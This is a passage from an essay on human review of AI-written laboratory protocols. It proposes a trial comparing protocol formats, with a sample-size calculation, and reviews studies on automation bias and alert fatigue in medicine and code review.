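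Scenarios would be easy to adapt for the dye protocol. One reader could follow each liquid from container to container and add up the volumes. Another could compare every time, temperature and wavelength with the manufacturer's instructions, and a third could list the necessary controls before reading the protocol. This needs three sheets of paper and works with protocols written in prose. A single reviewer could make all three passes, although Porter and Votta did not test this.

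Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, independently repeated the experiment with the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They mention that differences in culture and skills made the materials difficult to use. Guided reading is therefore promising and takes little effort, but it is far from proven.

In both experiments, meetings did not raise the detection rate. The professionals in Porter and Votta's experiment first noticed 5.0% of the faults at the meeting, but the team's report left out another 6.7% that somebody had already found. Collecting written comments from each reviewer would avoid that loss.

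### A direct test with laboratory protocols

None of these experiments can replace one in which biologists review protocols. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run. Reviewers would look for planted defects in the same protocols presented as free prose, as pseudocode, and as a rendering of a machine-readable version. Half the reviewers would also see the results of automated consistency checks.

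Nobody should review the same protocol twice, because they would remember its defects. The organisers could instead prepare three sets of protocols, A, B and C, and rotate the formats:

| Group | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prose | Pseudocode | Rendering |
| 2 | Pseudocode | Rendering | Prose |
| 3 | Rendering | Prose | Pseudocode |

Each set would then appear in every format, so an unusually easy set could not give one format an advantage. The order of the sets would vary within each group to spread out the effects of practice and fatigue.

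A set might contain six protocols. Four would have two defects each, with each of the four defect classes appearing twice, and two would be sound as far as experts can tell. Without the sound protocols, reviewers could assume that every protocol had a defect. The sound protocols would also show how often each format leads to false alarms.

The hardest part is keeping the content the same across formats. Prose and pseudocode can both contain a "10" with no unit, but a machine-readable language that requires units would force whoever encodes the protocol to supply one or mark it as missing. Any benefit from that mark comes from the encoding, so the trial should report such defects separately from those that every format can carry unchanged, such as errors in the wavelength or the blank.

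Reviewers would need practice in all three formats before they start, and the organisers should record each reviewer's experience with code and with the assays. Everyone should also get the same reading instructions. If the pseudocode came with advice to trace each container and the prose did not, the advice might explain the whole difference in results between the two.

Software would record when a reviewer opens each protocol, makes each comment and finishes the review. Two biologists who did not know which format the reviewer had used would then classify every comment as a planted defect, a real defect that nobody planted, or a false alarm. The main outcome, chosen in advance, should be the detection rate, and time should be the secondary outcome.

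### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers find 50% of the defects in prose, and the organisers want to be able to detect an improvement to 65%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. The number of independent judgments needed in each format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

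where a judgment is one reviewer either finding or missing one defect, and p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. With 0.50 and 0.65, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2275 = 0.4775 and the divisor is 0.0225, so n is about 167.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to find more of everything. If each reviewer judges m defects and the correlation between those judgments is ρ, the number has to grow by a factor of

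1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each reviewer checks for eight defects and the correlation between one reviewer's judgments is 0.1, the number of judgments needed per format rises by a factor of 1.7, from 167 to 284. That requires 36 reviewers for each format, or 108 for all three.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Every row changes one thing from the first.

| Assumption | Reviewers per format |
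|---|---|
| 50% against 65%, eight defects each, correlation 0.1 | 36 |
| Sixteen defects each | 27 |
| Stricter threshold, to allow for three comparisons between formats | 48 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 65 |
| An improvement only to 60% | 82 |
| Only the two defects of one class | 92 |

The last row is a problem because experiments in other fields suggest that format helps with some defects and not with others, so an average over all four classes could hide the most useful result. A trial with 36 reviewers per format could measure the effect on defects in general reasonably well, but it would provide only weak evidence about missing controls. Researchers mainly interested in missing controls would do better to plant more defects of that kind.

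These figures are for reviewers who each read in only one format. Under the rotation, everyone reads in all three, so comparing each person's own results across formats cancels out differences in general carefulness. If a careful reviewer is equally careful in every format, 19 people would be enough to compare two formats, with eight defects in each.

That saving carries the risk that one format will change how people read the next. Porter and Votta did not let teams go back to free search after using scenarios, because they feared that the systematic method would affect how people searched afterwards. Similarly, someone who has just seen a rendering with a heading for controls may well look for controls in the next piece of prose. With 108 reviewers, the organisers could compare only the first set each person reads, before any other format has influenced them, and still have the planned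 80% power. The later sets would add precision and show whether the order mattered.

A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit. If two formats came out equal, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 10 percentage points either way. That result would rule out a large benefit from pseudocode, but not a gain of five points, which might matter to a laboratory that reads hundreds of AI-written protocols a month.

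Recruiting enough reviewers is feasible, since the auditing experiment had 395 experienced participants. Li and colleagues paid their reviewers $5 for each protocol with a planted error. At that rate, paying 108 people to read 18 protocols each would cost just under $10,000. The fee would have to be higher, though, because finding an unmarked error takes much longer than confirming a marked one.

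## Whether passed checks and frequent warnings make reviewers less careful

Suppose software checks the dye protocol, and the author responds by adding the missing unit and preparing more dye. The reviewer then sees the message "All checks passed", although the wavelength is still wrong and the plate still has no blank. If the message makes the reviewer read less carefully, those two defects are more likely to reach the laboratory than if nobody had run the checks.

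This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's advice or to stop checking where it gives none. A reviewer might also accept a wrong warning and, for instance, change a correct 595 nm to 450 nm. Alert fatigue is the separate problem of people dismissing all warnings, including the one about the dye shortage, after seeing too many pointless ones.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects in people reviewing laboratory protocols. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about drugs and marks suspicious areas on X-rays, and some comes from programming.

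### A worked example with invented figures

In an invented example, a protocol has 10 defects and software catches 5 of them. A reviewer working alone finds 60% of all defects. After seeing that the protocol has passed its checks, the same reviewer finds only 40% of the defects the software missed.

| | Reviewer alone | Software, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 5 defects the checks cover | 3 | 5 |
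| Found among the 5 defects they don't cover | 3 | 2 |
| Total found | 6 | 7 |

With the checks, two more of the defects they cover are found, but the reviewer finds one fewer of the defects that only a person could find. The checks therefore do more harm than good if missing an uncovered defect does more than twice as much harm as missing a covered one. That could easily be true of the dye protocol. Someone who runs out of dye can make more, but a wrong wavelength gives a full set of readings that may look usable.

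More generally, if software catches a share c of the defects and the reviewer finds a share a of the rest, the total share found is

c + (1 − c)a.

This is higher than the unaided rate, u, as long as a is above (u − c) / (1 − c), which here is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 20%. The reviewer's detection rate for unmarked defects could therefore fall from 60% to just over 20% while the total stayed above the unaided rate, and a laboratory that counted only the total would not notice the drop.

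### Errors that the software leaves unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. They chose 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty professional readers saw the X-rays with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without. The table shows how often readers recalled patients with cancer for more tests.

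| What the software had done | Readers with the marks | Readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 patients) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas (11 patients) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 patients) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray. Excluding those six, the rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the software and 54% without it, still a large difference. Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, but 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to explain that group's worse results.

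Some readers also failed to notice how badly the software was doing. It missed two-thirds of these cancers, about twice the proportion in earlier sessions. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly, or may have seen something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The second explanation is a particular concern for protocols, because a reviewer might wonder whether 450 nm is right and move on because the software had not flagged it.

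Prescribing is perhaps closer to protocol review, because the doctor checks a list of items and doses against what is known about them. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for them. The students missed 49% of the dangerous medicines when the software's alerts were off, 8% when the alerts were correct, and 78% when the alerts were on but failed to flag the danger.

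In that last condition, the software also gave a false alert about a safe medicine. Some students may have dealt with that alert, believed they had found the problem and stopped looking, so the 78% may not be due only to the missing alert. A reviewer who has just corrected a dye shortage could stop checking for the same reason.

Lyell and colleagues had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, but this general warning wasn't enough. They did not tell the students which kinds of error the software looked for, so the experiment can't show whether more specific information would have helped.

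Programmers behave in a similar way. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review short programs with planted faults. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of these faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. They found only about one in seven of the faults that GPT-4 had missed, by a rough calculation that mixes a mean with a median. Those faults may have been harder than average, but the developers also looked in fewer places. Their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for an equal number of unaided reviews.

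Automated checks may hinder the most skilled reviewers most. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed an experiment in which 50 readers saw 180 sets of X-rays both with and without the marking software. The original analysis had found no effect on average. They ranked the readers by the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy patients they recalled. With the software, the 44 lower-ranked readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the top six found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. This result needs confirming, because the groups were defined after the results were in and the top group had only six readers. If it holds for protocols, a "passed" message could most hinder experts who would otherwise have spotted an error such as a wrong wavelength.

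### Wrong warnings that people accept

When Lyell and colleagues' software gave a false alert, students left out the safe medicine 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts.

Experience offers some protection against relying too much on a system that has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

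Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six imaginary patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the three altered cases by about 28 points on average.

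A plausible reason can make a wrong warning more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with citations and could change their own. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the citations supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who found the answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support for it. Still, an AI checker that flagged 595 nm and cited a real paper on reading plates at 450 nm would probably persuade more reviewers than one that gave no source.

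### Warnings that people ignore

Hospital software often warns prescribers that two drugs may interact, and prescribers usually override the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found that prescribers overrode 79.8% of these alerts. An earlier analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported a rate of 90%.

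A high override rate does not by itself show carelessness, because many alerts are not worth acting on. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues found 37,229 potential drug interactions in the records of more than 2,000 patients at five Australian hospitals, of which 200 caused harm. If software had warned about every potential interaction, about one warning in 186 would have concerned one that caused harm. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the share of overrides that were mistakes ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

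Baysari and colleagues also compared two hospitals that introduced the alerts with three that introduced the same kind of record system without them. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of clinically relevant interactions or to the harm from those interactions. A warning system can therefore take up a lot of people's time and achieve little.

Evidence from programming is more mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes that received automated comments. Developers acted on many of the comments but complained that others were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant, and the changes took longer on average to close.

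AI protocol checkers could cause the same overload, because some general models flag so many sound protocols. A reviewer would quickly learn that most warnings are false. Fixed checks on units and volumes should cause much less overload, since they rarely raise false alarms if the protocol records its quantities correctly.

### The reply from advocates of checks

One argument for automated checks is that people usually do better with automated help than without it. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies, mostly of software that advises clinicians. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, but most of the research found that performance improved overall. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

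The harm can also be very small when the software is good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI model's help. Accuracy fell in 32 of them (0.6%) and rose in more. The model was wrong 120 times, but it misled a pathologist in only 12 cases by the researchers' strict definition.

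This is encouraging, but the model was right about 98% of the time, so pathologists had few opportunities to be misled. Fixed checks on a protocol may be just as reliable for what they cover and still miss almost every scientific error. The risk here is that a reviewer will treat passed checks on units and volumes as a sign that the whole protocol is sound.

A pass may be even less informative when a language model has revised the protocol until the compiler accepts it, because every protocol the reviewer sees will then have passed, whether the science is good or bad.

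Advocates also argue that checks free reviewers to concentrate on the science. If a reviewer in the worked example found 70% of the defects that the checks don't cover, instead of 40%, the average total found would rise from 7 to 8.5. This could happen, but Tufano and colleagues' experiment offers little evidence for it. Some developers in the experiment received a review that listed every planted fault, yet they saved no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A units or volume check might save more time, since checking that a trough holds enough dye is simpler than checking a comment on code.

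### Ways of presenting check results

"All checks passed" is a poor message because it doesn't tell the reviewer what the checks were. A more useful report on the partly corrected dye protocol would include the gaps:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Units | Every volume and duration has a unit |
| Dye | 26 mL prepared, 24 mL needed |
| Wavelength | The plate reader can measure at 450 nm. Not compared with the assay's requirements |
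| Controls | Not checked |

Some indirect evidence supports giving reviewers a list of unchecked items. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that drawing attention to the software's limits helped people find cancers, and *The message matters* reports that changing the wording of the software's recommendations also affected detection. Neither tested such a list. It would be nearly identical for every protocol, so reviewers might soon stop reading it. A question they had to answer, such as "Which wells are the blanks?", would be harder to skip.

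A laboratory could also withhold the software's results until the reviewer has written comments. In the worked example, the reviewer would find three covered and three uncovered defects, and the software would then add the two covered ones that the reviewer had missed. The total would be eight, one more than when the reviewer sees the software's results first. However, the reviewer would spend time looking for missing units that a program could have found.

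*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* supports having reviewers search before they see the software's marks. People who searched each X-ray first missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds.

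The software probably has to enforce the order. Alberdi and colleagues told readers to examine the X-rays before looking at the marks, but the marks were available throughout. Reviewers who comment first may still accept wrong warnings. Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered before they saw the AI system's advice, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted. The order may also matter less in other kinds of work. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

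It may be best for the author to fix missing units and impossible volumes before the review, since a human reviewer adds little by looking for them, and for the reviewer to comment on the science before seeing an AI checker's opinion of it.

Ranking warnings by importance could reduce alert fatigue. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, where patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when software showed only the alerts about those combinations. But cutting the number of alerts does not always work. The 2024 analysis found a 90% override rate even though some hospitals had already adjusted their systems to show far fewer alerts. Hiding minor warnings also gives reviewers more chances to assume wrongly that no warning means no problem, so the checking software's report should state how many warnings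 it has hidden and let the reviewer open them.

Making somebody responsible for the result may also help. *Check the box!* summarises flight-simulator experiments in which people relied less blindly on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Working in pairs made no difference, so a second reviewer who sees the same "passed" message may not add much protection. In one of these experiments, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better, but Lyell and colleagues conclude that attempts to make people verify automated advice have had limited success.

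A laboratory could also test its reviewers by occasionally planting a known error, such as a wrong wavelength or a missing blank, in a protocol that has passed its checks. Reviewers would know that this happens but not when, and the laboratory would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the protocol. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that X-ray readers adjust how careful they are to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the software to miss. If protocol reviewers do the same, planted errors could keep them alert, though there seems to be no direct evidence that this works for protocols.

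Planted errors would at least measure how well people review protocols that have passed, though a small laboratory would need a long time to collect enough results. If its reviewers found 8 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. That interval is too wide to tell whether the "passed" message had lowered the rate from 60%.
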